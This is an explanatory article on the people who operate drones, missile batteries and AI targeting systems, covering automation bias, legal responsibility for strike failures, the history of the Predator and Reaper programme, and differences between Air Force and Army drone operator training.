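# Human operators in remotely piloted and automated weapons, and who answers when they fail

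## Who operates these weapons, and the kinds of responsibility

Remotely piloted aircraft, missile batteries and AI targeting systems do part of the work that soldiers and pilots once did by hand. A remotely piloted aircraft, or "drone", has nobody on board; people on the ground fly it through a data link. A missile battery such as the American Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on them with very little human input. Targeting software analyzes intelligence and suggests what to strike. All of these systems still depend on people, many of whom never touch the weapon. Since the 1990s, armed forces have repeatedly changed who does these jobs, how much experience the jobs require and how much of the work is automated.

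When a remotely piloted or automated weapon kills the wrong people, being responsible can mean having been able to prevent the failure, being found at fault by an inquiry, or being punished. These often apply to different people. For example, an engineer could have prevented a death by designing a clearer display, but the inquiry may fault only the crew who misread the existing one, and their commander may be the one who is dismissed.

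### One strike, step by step

Suppose American forces plan to use an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, to destroy a house that an enemy unit uses as a command post. First, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, sets priorities and decides what kinds of target matter. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on choosing and attacking targets, lists this guidance as the first of six phases and assessment of the damage as the last.

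Intelligence analysts then build the case for attacking the house, together with "targeteers", the specialists who study targets and work out how to attack them. A house is normally a civilian object. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives nearly the same example, in which the house becomes a lawful target only if the enemy puts it to military use and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The legality of the strike therefore depends on what the analysts believe is happening inside. Other intelligence agencies check their evidence, and staff confirm that the house still matters as a target and that an attack would comply with the law of war. If it turns out to be a clinic or a mosque, it belongs on the no-strike list, a database of protected sites.

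Weapons specialists next choose a bomb and use Pentagon-mandated software to estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A military lawyer reviews the plan against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. The lawyer gives advice, but commanders and operators decide. The joint force commander approves the ranked list that includes the house, and an air operations centre turns that list into a tasking order for the squadrons.

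Mission planners and intelligence specialists at the squadron must make sure the targeting data are valid. Where electronic transfer of the data is impossible or fails, the U.S. Air Force asks them to check each coordinate, elevation and fuse setting. Maintainers prepare the aircraft and its weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, an enlisted crew member operates the sensors and weapons, and a mission coordinator joins them when required. The enlisted crew member, called the sensor operator, also marks the target with a laser (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). For a planned target, the authority to fire normally passes down to the crew. After the strike, analysts study video and other intelligence to judge whether it had its intended effect and whether to repeat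 it. Finding out whether civilians died is a separate job, and from 2022 the Pentagon assigned dedicated civilian-harm staff to it.

Many targets appear too suddenly for the longer process, so staff run through a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), sometimes within minutes. "Fix" means identifying the target and its exact position; "target" means choosing a weapon, repeating the checks on civilian harm and protected sites, and obtaining approval. If the sensors lose the target on the way, the crew may have to identify it again. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost in one step, and its crew may then fire without a lengthy approval process. A hurried strike depends more on the judgment of a few people. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that it also allows less time for coordination and less thought about fuses and angles of attack, and that the weapon is sometimes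 poorly suited to the job.

Three more groups influence every strike, though no tasking order lists them. Designers decide what the crew's screens show and which warnings sound. Buyers in the weapons programme offices decide how many operators and how much training to fund, and which faults to accept. Testers run operational tests, in which ordinary military users work the system in realistic conditions, and report what goes wrong. The planning that should connect all this work to the people at the console is called human systems integration. It covers crew numbers, skills, training, workload and displays, and most of it happens years before anyone fires the weapon.

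### From manual control to autonomous weapons

Under manual control, a person performs the task. Reaper crews fly their aircraft by remote control. But Bentley notes that if a Reaper loses its data link, it can fly itself to a preset area and wait there until the crew regains control.

In supervisory control, a person watches an automated system and steps in when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, lists the supervisor's five tasks as planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The standard military example is the Patriot missile system. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe its two modes in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In the automatic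 mode, which they connect with the shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the battery fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds.

The two modes are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce. Level 1 is fully manual, and at level 10 the computer acts without involving the human. Although the two modes are only one level apart, an operator who freezes prevents a launch in the first and permits one in the second.

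A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, but it does not fire weapons itself. Israel's Gospel, for example, recommends targets to intelligence analysts. The person deciding has full formal authority, but the software has already influenced which targets they consider.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an arguable early example, the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. A weapon can be autonomous and also under "supervisory control", because the first term describes the weapon's capacity and the second describes a person's job. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,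 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises.

The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. According to Just Security, a machine's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the machine could do and which mode commanders had ordered.

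### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, such as a console's warning that a friendly aircraft is an enemy missile. They trace the bias to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's training and rules. Their starkest example, which involves neither weapons nor AI, is the British Post Office's trust in a faulty accounting system. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people who ran local branches were stealing than that the software was faulty, and 736 branch operators faced wrongful prosecution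 for embezzlement.

Experiments support this. In a 2008 study by Manzey and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, participants supervised a simulated system while handling other tasks, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid improved their work overall, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of them followed it. Participants who had worked with the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. Missile crews have more training than people doing a simulated task, but also more fear and less time. The one-half figure should therefore not be applied to soldiers, though the direction of the effect is harder to dismiss.

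Supervisors lose their manual skills because they use them only when the automation fails. Better automation makes failures rarer, and those that remain tend to be cases its designers didn't foresee. The supervisor then has to notice the failure, work out what the machine has been doing, and do by hand a task last practised months ago. Manzey's group recommended medium levels of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

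Removing automation is not a general solution, because a person doing everything by hand under time pressure becomes overloaded and inconsistent. Cummings and colleagues report a missile-control simulation in which operators gave only high-level instructions but still performed markedly worse when supervising 16 missiles than when supervising 8 or 12. They also describe military users who tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed display gave them too much work. The simplified one, in which software had already narrowed the options, didn't show enough detail for them to understand the problem.

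### Four ways experience leaves a system

An armed force can abolish an analyst's or tester's post without assigning the work to anyone else. It then loses whatever that person knew about a radar's false tracks or a database's outdated entries, unless somebody wrote it down.

The military can also keep the post and transfer the person. The person's knowledge then survives in another unit, which may benefit from it, and a commander could in principle bring it back. When Air Force officials looked for Reaper sensor operators, they chose experienced aircrew who already understood checklists and how to work on a crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper* reports that the next group was to come entirely from other aircraft, so other crews lost the airmanship that the Reaper gained.

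A third way is to give the job to a novice because planners think the machine needs less skill. This loss is the hardest to spot on a staffing table because the number of filled posts stays the same. Recruiting veterans does not entirely prevent it, since flying experience does not fully prepare someone for a particular drone. The same magazine describes Reaper crews who went straight from a course of a few months to combat missions and were soon training others. On most aircraft, becoming an instructor takes many more flying hours.

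Finally, automation can reduce the operator's job to watching. Veterans keep the same post and rank, but their skills fade from lack of practice. Different people make these four decisions: legislators and ministers cut posts, personnel offices move people, planners set the entry standard, and engineers and commanders decide how much the machine does. Anyone asking who could have prevented a failure has to know which of these decisions came before it.

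Leaving operators out of design decisions is a separate fault. Experienced, well-practiced crews may be at the console even though nobody asked them what the screen should show or how fast a person can read it. Kahn and colleagues stress that even the most experienced users can over-rely on a machine with a poor interface, so assigning more veterans will not fix the problem. A design that veterans helped shape can still fail when a novice uses it.

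### Kinds of responsibility

Criminal responsibility belongs to an individual. A prosecutor must prove that the accused committed a defined crime with the state of mind it requires, and the penalty can be prison. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes, but the United States, Israel and Russia have not joined it, and their soldiers usually answer, if at all, to their own military courts.

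Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, it applies to a military commander who knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps. A commander who orders a crime is instead guilty of ordering it. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, so it is hard to apply to machines. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks. The formation scatters, and the swarm searches for single tanks and attacks in a way that breaks the law of war. It is unclear whether the commander is responsible for that attack, and some writers see this as a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

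Under disciplinary responsibility, service members answer to their own armed force for disobeying an order or neglecting a duty, and carelessness can be enough. Penalties run from a reprimand to loss of rank, pay or command. The U.S. Air Force explains that rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. A crew can therefore break its orders while carrying out a lawful strike.

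State responsibility means that a country answers for unlawful acts by its armed forces. It must end the breach and make reparation for the harm, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. Governments also pay bereaved families without admitting responsibility, so a payment alone does not establish who was responsible.

Manufacturers are usually held responsible through civil lawsuits over defective products. American courts make such suits hard to win against arms makers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors who build military equipment to reasonably precise specifications that the government approved, and who warn it of dangers they know about. The same year, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and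 companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992.

### Honest mistakes, and two kinds of inquiry

The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to attack civilians. A crew that sincerely and reasonably mistakes a family's car for an enemy vehicle lacks that intent. For the crime of causing excessive civilian harm, courts similarly weigh the harm the attacker expected against the advantage they anticipated, given the information available at the time. Whether a mistake was reasonable can matter because international judges trying crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for guilt. A person who fires without caring who is in the car could therefore be convicted despite claiming a mistake. The Rome Statute's wording is narrower, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers recklessness.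 They also disagree about whether a state breaches the law when its forces make a reasonable mistake.

Most failures with automated weapons therefore lead to an inquiry, and different kinds of inquiry have different purposes and rules. Safety investigators try to establish what caused the event and how to prevent another. To encourage candour, U.S. Air Force safety boards can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use testimony given under that promise to punish them. A disciplinary inquiry examines whether a particular person breached a duty and deserves a sanction, and that person needs a chance to answer the charge. The Air Force runs a separate accident investigation to gather evidence it can use in public, in lawsuits and in disciplinary cases.

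The two inquiries ask different questions, so both can be right even when they seem to clash. Safety investigators may list an operator's wrong button press among the causes, while a disciplinary inquiry clears the operator because most trained people would have made the same mistake. Problems arise when readers mistake a finding of cause for a finding of fault. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper on the often-repeated claim that human error alone causes 94 percent of American road crashes. Zipper objects that blaming the road user implies that nobody else could have prevented the crash.

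## The Predator and Reaper programme: operators and engineers from prototype to standard purchase

The Reaper grew out of the Predator, a smaller and slower drone that first flew in July 1994. A Pentagon demonstration project managed the Predator until 1998, followed by an Air Force rapid-acquisition office called Big Safari until 2006, and then an ordinary programme office. Each handover changed whom an operator could approach about a fault and how soon an engineer would fix it.

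### The demonstration project, 1994–1998

No armed service asked for the Predator. In November 1993 the Pentagon created the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, a civilian body, because congressional staff and defence officials believed the services were failing to develop cheap, effective drones quickly. The office chose the sensors, the data links and the layout of the ground control station, where the crew sits. It did most of this without input from the people who would operate the aircraft, according to *Predator Acquisition Program Transition From Rapid To Standard Processes*, a master's thesis by an Air Force major (Robotham, 2012).

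In 1994 the Pentagon put the Predator into a new scheme, the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, which let troops try a nearly finished technology before the military committed to buying it. Operators therefore influenced the design only after the main choices had been made, but they drew on experience from real operations. Crews took the Predator to the Balkans in July 1995, and their experience led engineers to improve its voice relay and to work on de-icing its wings. Ice helped to end that first deployment in November 1995, but the de-icing work took years. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) reports that when NATO went to war over Kosovo in March 1999, Air Combat Command, which was responsible for the Air Force's combat squadrons, still balked at sending the version with de-icing gear. The manufacturer, General Atomics, had not delivered the manuals for it.

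An Army-led unit of aviators flew the first Predator missions in the Balkans after the Air Force and the Navy had declined to run them. According to Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* (2010), the Air Force then quickly reversed itself. Its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, saw that Congress liked the Predator and that the aircraft would enter service whatever he did. He also distrusted the Army, whose operators were crashing another drone, the Hunter, at an alarming rate. He formed a Predator squadron before the Pentagon had chosen a service to run the aircraft, and staffed it with experienced pilots. "If Predator fails, it won't be because of our pilots," he said. The squadron took over operations in September 1996.

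The programme came closest to removing experienced operators when the Air Force replaced the Army unit that had flown the aircraft in combat while working out its faults. But Ehrhard describes a contest between services and no dismissals, and the Army's chief of staff gave way in return for a promise of reconnaissance support. In 1998, Army and Marine Corps officers lost another argument, over a planned common control system that would have let ground forces steer the Predator and its cameras over their own areas. The Pentagon's comptroller ordered the Air Force to make the Predator fully compatible with the system, but the Air Force appealed and won.

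The Air Force had acquired what Ehrhard called "an undeveloped prototype". Pentagon testers had already found it deficient in reliability, documentation and support for pilot training. The squadron had little say over the design. Its first operational commander, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Hampton, recalled that his people had to start from scratch, making everything from parts bins to flight-test routines.

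### Big Safari and the short route to the engineers

In 1998 the Air Force took full control of the Predator programme and gave Big Safari the job of buying and modifying the aircraft. This office, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, had specialised since the 1950s in small numbers of unusual and often secret aircraft. It skipped many of the usual reviews, tests and documents and aimed to deliver an "80 percent solution" quickly. Its director, William Grimes, picked his own staff and stationed some of them at General Atomics' plant in California, alongside the company's engineers.

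This arrangement proved able to work quickly during the Kosovo war. Controllers watching Predator video could see Serbian vehicles but struggled to direct attack pilots to them, because they could only describe the terrain and buildings over the radio. On April 14, 1999, the Air Force told Big Safari to fit a laser designator, which marks a target for other aircraft, within three weeks. By the third day the team had chosen a laser turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters. A crew flew a converted Predator over a Nevada test range on May 4, one day before the deadline. The front landing gear collapsed on touchdown and wrecked the turret, which delayed the work by another eight days. On June 2 a sensor operator, Master Sergeant Jeff Guay, aimed the laser at a building where a Serbian crew had hidden a vehicle, and an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it.

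Guay had been an imagery analyst before he ran the Predator's cameras, and Grimes had recruited him into Big Safari. So the team that modified the aircraft included one of its operators, who used the modification in combat seven weeks after the order.

The same informality made the change easy to undo. Nobody had made the laser an official requirement, so when the aircraft came home, Air Combat Command removed the turrets and put them in storage. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding the Air Force in Europe, was furious to discover this when he took over Air Combat Command in early 2000.

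Big Safari also listened to people outside the Air Force. In December 2001 Christopher Manuel, an Army Special Forces warrant officer who was about to search caves in Afghanistan, visited its Ohio office during his Christmas leave and met Grimes and some of his experts. Manuel wanted to watch Predator video of an area before his team walked into it. Big Safari had recently built a video receiver for gunships in under two weeks, and its engineers adapted the idea. By early January Manuel was in California helping to test a receiver the size of a shoebox. This link, later called ROVER, gave ground troops part of what their services had failed to win in 1998, although they could not steer the camera.

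Manuel was also lucky that he came from a town twenty miles from the base and knew which office to visit. A system that depends on such visits serves the operators who can make them. People remember stories like his because the request succeeded.

### Arming the aircraft

In June 2000 General Jumper chose the Hellfire, a 100-pound Army anti-tank missile. In July a colonel briefed him on two plans for fitting it, one taking three months with high technical risk and the other taking nine months with medium risk. Jumper then spoke privately in his office with Thomas Cassidy, the president of the manufacturer, General Atomics, while the Air Force's own team waited in the conference room. Cassidy offered to do the work in two months for $2 million. Jumper came back and told Big Safari to pursue both plans, with $3 million.

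Engineers first had to make sure that firing the missile would not destroy the aircraft. They calculated that the missile would be 16 feet ahead of the Predator's nose within a quarter of a second, so its exhaust would not have time to do much damage. They strengthened the wings and loosened the spring that holds the missile on its rail, from 600 pounds of resistance to about 235, because a stiffer spring might have torn a wing off at launch.

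Legal and treaty questions then delayed the work for longer than any technical problem Whittle describes in those months. Air Force lawyers stopped all hands-on work for ten days until congressional leaders approved the new project. Pentagon officials also had to decide whether an armed Predator counted as a ground-launched cruise missile under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. Until they did, nobody could attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so the engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and tested the wiring. The officials reached a decision on December 22. A Predator first fired a Hellfire in flight on February 16, 2001, and in combat on October 7.

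By Whittle's dates, the first launch in flight came almost eight months after Jumper's decision and the first combat shot more than fifteen months after it, so Robotham cannot be right that Big Safari met a four-month deadline with a shot in Afghanistan. The work was still very fast. Robotham compares it with the F-22 fighter, which passed its first formal milestone in 1981 and its last in 2005. That comparison somewhat favours Big Safari, since the F-22 needed a new airframe and engines, while the Army already had thousands of Hellfires.

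The missile was also poorly suited to the new job. When the team fired Hellfires into an adobe building that the CIA had paid for, the missiles went through the wall and buried themselves in the ground. The CIA wanted to kill Osama bin Laden in such a house, and anyone inside who was not very close to the explosion would probably have survived. The team began asking the Army whether it could make the missile throw out more fragments. The CIA had become another customer with influence over the weapon, because it was paying for tests and setting the target.

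### A crew spread across the world

Early Predator crews had to work fairly near the war. In September 2000 a Big Safari team flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan from more than 3,000 miles away, while a second team launched and landed them in Uzbekistan. A consultant to Big Safari then worked out how to move the pilot to the United States. The launch team controls take-off over a direct radio link, which reaches about 150 miles, and the distant crew then takes over by satellite. The aircraft's signal travels by satellite to an antenna in Europe, then crosses the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable. Crews flew the first armed missions this way in 2001, from a control station in the CIA's parking lot.

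Cullen's 2011 MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, is the fullest study of the people in this system. He completed it while an Air Force officer. *Predatory networks*, a detailed commentary on the thesis by Geographical Imaginations, reports that he interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts in 2009 and 2010, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. Heavy redactions hide parts of the thesis.

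Cullen found that the first crews had a narrow job, and he calls them "a passive source of data". The pilot programmed the autopilot to fly from target to target and monitored the route, while two sensor operators found and filmed the targets. The control station could not handle classified information, so a planning cell worked in a tent outside. Before a mission, the cell received a list of 50 to 300 targets from the air operations centre in Italy, and it passed instructions to the crew by telephone or through the tent flaps. Ten to twelve analysts in the United States studied a lower-quality copy of the video.

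Over several years, crews and their commanders changed this by rearranging the station and their own duties to get direct contact with the people who used their pictures. In 2002 and 2003, Air Force pilots and sensor operators returning from work with the CIA argued successfully for flying the regular missions from Nevada, where they would have better access to secure networks and intelligence. The planning cell disappeared in 2003, and a single mission intelligence coordinator took a seat inside the station, which needed new equipment to accommodate the role. This is the clearest case in the programme of operators redesigning their own work. It also eliminated the planners' posts in the field, though the coordinator took over their link to the outside world.

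The result was what Cullen calls a distributed crew. A pilot and sensor operator in Nevada might talk by voice or secure chat with a commander, a military lawyer, video analysts and a controller on the ground beside the troops, all in different places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force RPA Pilots Facing Intense Ops Tempo, Long Road to Dwell* describes Reaper missions of more than 20 hours, which crews fly in shifts of at most eight hours. A crew member may therefore fire at a vehicle that a colleague identified on an earlier shift. The Predator crew that took the blame for the 2010 Uruzgan strike worked in such a network.

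Cullen lists trust in automation, along with experience, skill and social interaction, among the factors that shaped how people and machines worked together. His supervisor, the historian of technology David Mindell, told MIT News that the Predator's planners first envisioned a fully autonomous aircraft, yet it needs hundreds of people to operate. The early division of work fits the planners' vision, since the autopilot flew the route while the crew collected pictures. Crews later gained influence mainly by interpreting those pictures and joining in decisions, and much less by taking back control of the flying.

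Arming the aircraft raised the crews' standing further and, Cullen writes, made pilots "decision makers". When the Reaper arrived, one squadron adopted the vocabulary of fighter crews, in which a sensor operator flew a "targeting pod" instead of operating a "sensor ball". Some sensor operators felt so present over the battlefield that they spoke of becoming the camera. Yet Draper and Ruff (2002), writing on how to design controls for drone crews, noted that operators received almost all their information by eye, without the sounds and motion that a pilot on board would notice. They also noted that signal delays and poor crew coordination had already harmed missions.

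Cullen was a fighter pilot, more than half of his interviewees were pilots, and the list includes no engineers. His account of crews reshaping the control station therefore comes largely from the crews themselves, who had reason to prefer a story in which they rose from low-status to high-status work. The physical changes, such as the disappearance of the tent and the new seat, are harder to dispute.

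### The 2006 programme office

Big Safari had taken on a programme of 13 Predator systems with four aircraft each. By March 2005 the Air Force wanted as many as 15 squadrons, and in July 2006 it moved the programme to a dedicated office. The new staff summed up their orders as "normalize but don't slow down", meaning that they had to adopt standard methods while delivering aircraft as quickly as before.

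Robotham reports that most of the California staff moved to the new office, and many kept working for Big Safari as well. But the director could no longer choose most recruits. The military and civilian personnel systems sent newly commissioned lieutenants and people who had never worked in government purchasing. Between 2006 and 2010 the staff supporting the Predator and Reaper grew by 62 percent, so the proportion of experienced people fell even though few of them had left. The lack of experience was worst in logistics, because the Pentagon had relied on contractors for maintenance since the 1990s and now had few people who knew how to set up a government repair depot.

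The route for requests also became longer. At first, users still contacted the office directly, and the office ran their forum. Then Air Combat Command took over collecting and ranking their requests. In 2009 the programme's cost pushed it into the top category of oversight, and authority over major decisions moved from a general at Wright-Patterson to the Pentagon. An operator with an idea now had to persuade a headquarters before an engineer would act on it. Operators lost influence, but some of it went to other operators, because a ranked list protects squadrons that have no contacts in the office. Robotham gives few dated examples of requests after 2006, so it is hard to measure how much slower changes became.

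General Atomics kept its strong position throughout. It was the only supplier of the aircraft, and it owned the technical data that the government needed to open its own depot, because nobody had bought the data at the start. If it had sold the data, the company would have lost maintenance work. Its managers were also still dealing with mostly the same people in California, and had little reason to think the rules had changed.

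### The case for the slow way

In the standard process, a programme defines a need, reduces the risks with prototypes, completes the engineering and passes operational tests before full production. In August 1997 the Pentagon let the Predator enter at the last stage. Much of what later went wrong came from skipping work that the earlier stages would have required.

When the Air Force took over the Predator, it did not know how often components failed, had no list of the spares it needed and lacked technical orders for operating and maintaining the system. In the five months after September 2001, Predators flew from four locations, and in 2002 a shortage of spare parts almost halted operations. Congress added money for spares, but some parts took eighteen months to make, and no one could reliably predict which would run out.

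To keep aircraft production on schedule, the programme made most of its quick fixes to the ground control station, where the crews worked, rather than to the aircraft. Each change may have answered a real request, but the station went from three versions when the demonstration ended to more than twenty by 2009, and each version needed its own operating and maintenance instructions.

Mica Endsley, a departing chief scientist of the Air Force, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul* that the stations had been "designed by engineers for engineers". The Air Force had rushed them into service without human factors engineering, the study of how people read displays and use controls, and crews had to hunt for information on badly placed screens. She gave this as one reason remotely piloted aircraft had six times the accident rate of crewed ones. A replacement station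 was due in 2017, more than twenty years after the first deployment.

Endsley's complaint is hard to reconcile with the stories of Guay and Manuel. Big Safari gave operators quick access to engineers, but the operators asked for things they could name, such as a laser or a video link. Few would have asked for a study of how a tired novice reads a warning at the end of a night shift. Such studies belong to human systems integration, which the rapid route left out. The people who could have prevented a crash caused by a confusing screen were therefore mostly officials who had chosen the schedule years earlier. In the clearest penalty in Robotham's history, the Pentagon took back more than $100 million in 2009 because the programme was missing its financial targets, not because of problems with displays or safety.

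The Predator programme completed only 15 of the 56 documents required in its category, yet in 2010 the fleet was available for missions 93 percent of the time. Robotham asks whether the other 41 were necessary. But availability is weak evidence of whether crews could read their screens. Her narrower advice, to buy some basic maintenance data at the start even when in a hurry, is easier to accept.

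### Culture, budgets and wartime demand

Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues that the Air Force's "uneven and halting approach" to the Predator resulted from competing cultural norms, or shared ideas about how members of a group ought to behave. Such competition would lead a service to press ahead at some times and hold back at others, as the Air Force did when Fogleman fought to get the Predator and the service then put the aircraft's lasers in a storeroom. Blair and Helms, one of them a Predator instructor pilot, also hold that the main obstacle to combining crewed and remote aircraft is cultural rather than technological.

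Ehrhard's history counts against a cruder version of this argument, that pilots resisted drones simply to protect their jobs. He found that the Air Force had invested fairly steadily in drones for some thirty years before the Predator, often encouraged by rivalry between its own commands. Those earlier drones failed largely because they had no cheap, reliable way to determine their position, and because satellites and crewed aircraft did the work better. Ehrhard was an assistant to the Air Force chief of staff when the study appeared, and the Air Force Association's own institute published it, so a defence of the service is unsurprising. However, he had called the Predator's long-term viability doubtful in a dissertation of June 2000.

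Money and war explain the timing better than culture. Before September 2001 the Air Force planned a small fleet and asked for only about $4 million a year for research and development. Its production request then jumped from $30.5 million for 2002 to $124.1 million for 2003, far too quickly for a change in what pilots valued to explain it. Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, attributes the drone's rise to a combination of institutional pressures, technology and outside events, and examines how far the September 11 attacks created an opportunity for it.

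Budgets do not fully explain the delay, though. Congress gave the programme more than the Air Force requested in every year from 2000 to 2006. By 2008 the programme often had more money than it could spend on time, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates still thought the Air Force was moving too slowly and set up a task force to get more surveillance aircraft to Iraq. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* cites his memoir on the service's early reluctance to add aircraft, control stations and crews. Shortages of spares and trained staff explain some of the delay, but they resulted partly from the service's own funding choices.

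The weakness of Lee's explanation is that two opposing norms can fit almost any sequence of events after the fact. She maintains that a cultural argument can meet the ordinary standards of causal testing, and the stored lasers offer a small test. Air Combat Command removed them in 1999. Within months of Jumper's arrival in 2000, and before the wartime money arrived, it announced that the Predator would find and mark targets. A new commander's beliefs made the difference. This fits Lee's explanation better than a purely budgetary one, though it may show only how much one determined general can do.

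Her case looks strongest on careers. She notes that until the Air Force began setting up more drone bases in 2016, a drone pilot who hoped to command a wing could do so only at Creech in Nevada. By then the service had insisted on qualified officers as pilots for two decades, but had given them few opportunities to advance.

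## Who may fly: Air Force officers and Army enlisted operators

The Army offered an alternative to the Air Force's rule that only qualified officers could fly drones. In 2009 its soldiers began flying a version of the Predator, and they later moved to the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a close relative that General Atomics also builds. Like the Air Force's Reaper, the Gray Eagle is used to watch the ground for many hours and carries Hellfire missiles, but it is flown by an enlisted soldier, often not long out of high school, rather than an officer.

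In *AF RPA Training*, Matwick (2017), an Air Force officer who flew F-16s before moving to Predators and Reapers, compared how the two services train these crews. He concluded that service culture was the main reason for the remaining differences. General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, had instead emphasized differences between the aircraft, telling a Senate committee in 2016 that the Gray Eagle and the Reaper were "totally different systems".

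### From borrowed pilots to a drone career

General Fogleman wanted the Air Force to treat the Predator like any other aircraft. He chose experienced pilots for it, who were instructors and had not volunteered. Navigators could join only if they had obtained a pilot's licence on their own. General Jumper later said that the Air Force would have lost the programme if it had had crashes like the Army's.

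There was little evidence that cockpit experience prevents drone crashes. When the Air Force's research laboratory surveyed Predator pilots in 1998, they overwhelmingly called experience in crewed aircraft essential, but they were judging the value of their own qualifications, and nobody had formally analysed the job. A 1999 Army briefing, which the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Aviation Rated Crew Members*, put the Army's drone accident rate since 1996 at about the Predator's level. The slide gives no flight hours, so it is also weak evidence, but it does not suggest that Fogleman's pilots did much better.

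Pilots typically flew the Predator for three years and then went back to their old aircraft, so squadrons kept losing the people who knew the drone best. According to *Dark Horizon* (Byrnes, 2015), commanders also often sent their least competitive officers to fly the Predator. Pilots came to see the posting as a punishment.

In 2005 the Air Force tried out a lieutenant named Leslie, who had left pilot training because of motion sickness. He passed the ordinary Predator course without special preparation, though one student proves little, especially one who had already flown solo. His squadron then would not let him fly because nobody had settled whether he counted as a pilot, whether he could sign a flight authorization, or how he should log his hours. The Air Force cancelled the trial in October 2006 without explanation, and he transferred to missiles.

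General Norton Schwartz, a transport pilot who became chief of staff in 2008, revived the plan for a separate drone career that his predecessor had cancelled. Trial classes began in January 2009, and Leslie graduated from the last one. In the regular course, which opened in 2010, students spend 39 hours flying a light aircraft and 47 hours practising instrument flying in a simulator, then learn drone tactics at simulated consoles. The dropout rate fell from 36 percent in 2011 to 10 percent in 2016.

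### The Army's operators

The Army's approach began in 1986, when a colonel told five sergeants to work out how the Army could use drones. They bought model aircraft kits on a tiny budget, and a civilian hobbyist at their base, Fort Huachuca in Arizona, taught them to fly the models. Each sergeant had a different trade, and as they learned one another's jobs they wrote a course for soldiers who would fly the aircraft, run its camera and do some of the maintenance.

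Landing was harder to hand over to enlisted soldiers. When the Army started flying Predators in 2009, warrant officers, the technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, did the take-offs and landings, then passed the controls to enlisted "cruise" operators. The Army paid General Atomics to add automatic take-off and landing and a point-and-click interface, which let an enlisted soldier fly the whole mission without landing the drone by hand.

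Gray Eagle operators need a higher entrance score in surveillance and communications than soldiers in any other Army job. They take an eight-week general course and then the Gray Eagle course, which Matwick lists as both 20 and 25 weeks long. If the school works five days a week, the two courses take 140 to 165 training days. A new Air Force drone pilot spends 113 training days on the general course and 77 more learning the Reaper. Crews who take off and land the Reaper by hand need another 32 days, at about $99,000 each.

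The difference in training time is therefore modest, although the Air Force figure excludes the pilot's university degree and officer training, and the Army's operator also learns the sensor operator's job. The Air Force saved far more when it stopped relying on borrowed pilots. Full pilot training cost about $560,000 per graduate, compared with $65,000 for the general drone course. At Matwick's hourly rate, the 44 flying hours on the Reaper course add about $210,000. Teaching and flying in the Army's two courses together cost roughly $150,000.

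Rank also affects who commands the mission. An Air Force pilot commands it while flying the aircraft, but an Army operator only works the controls, and the officer or warrant officer who leads the platoon keeps authority over the operation.

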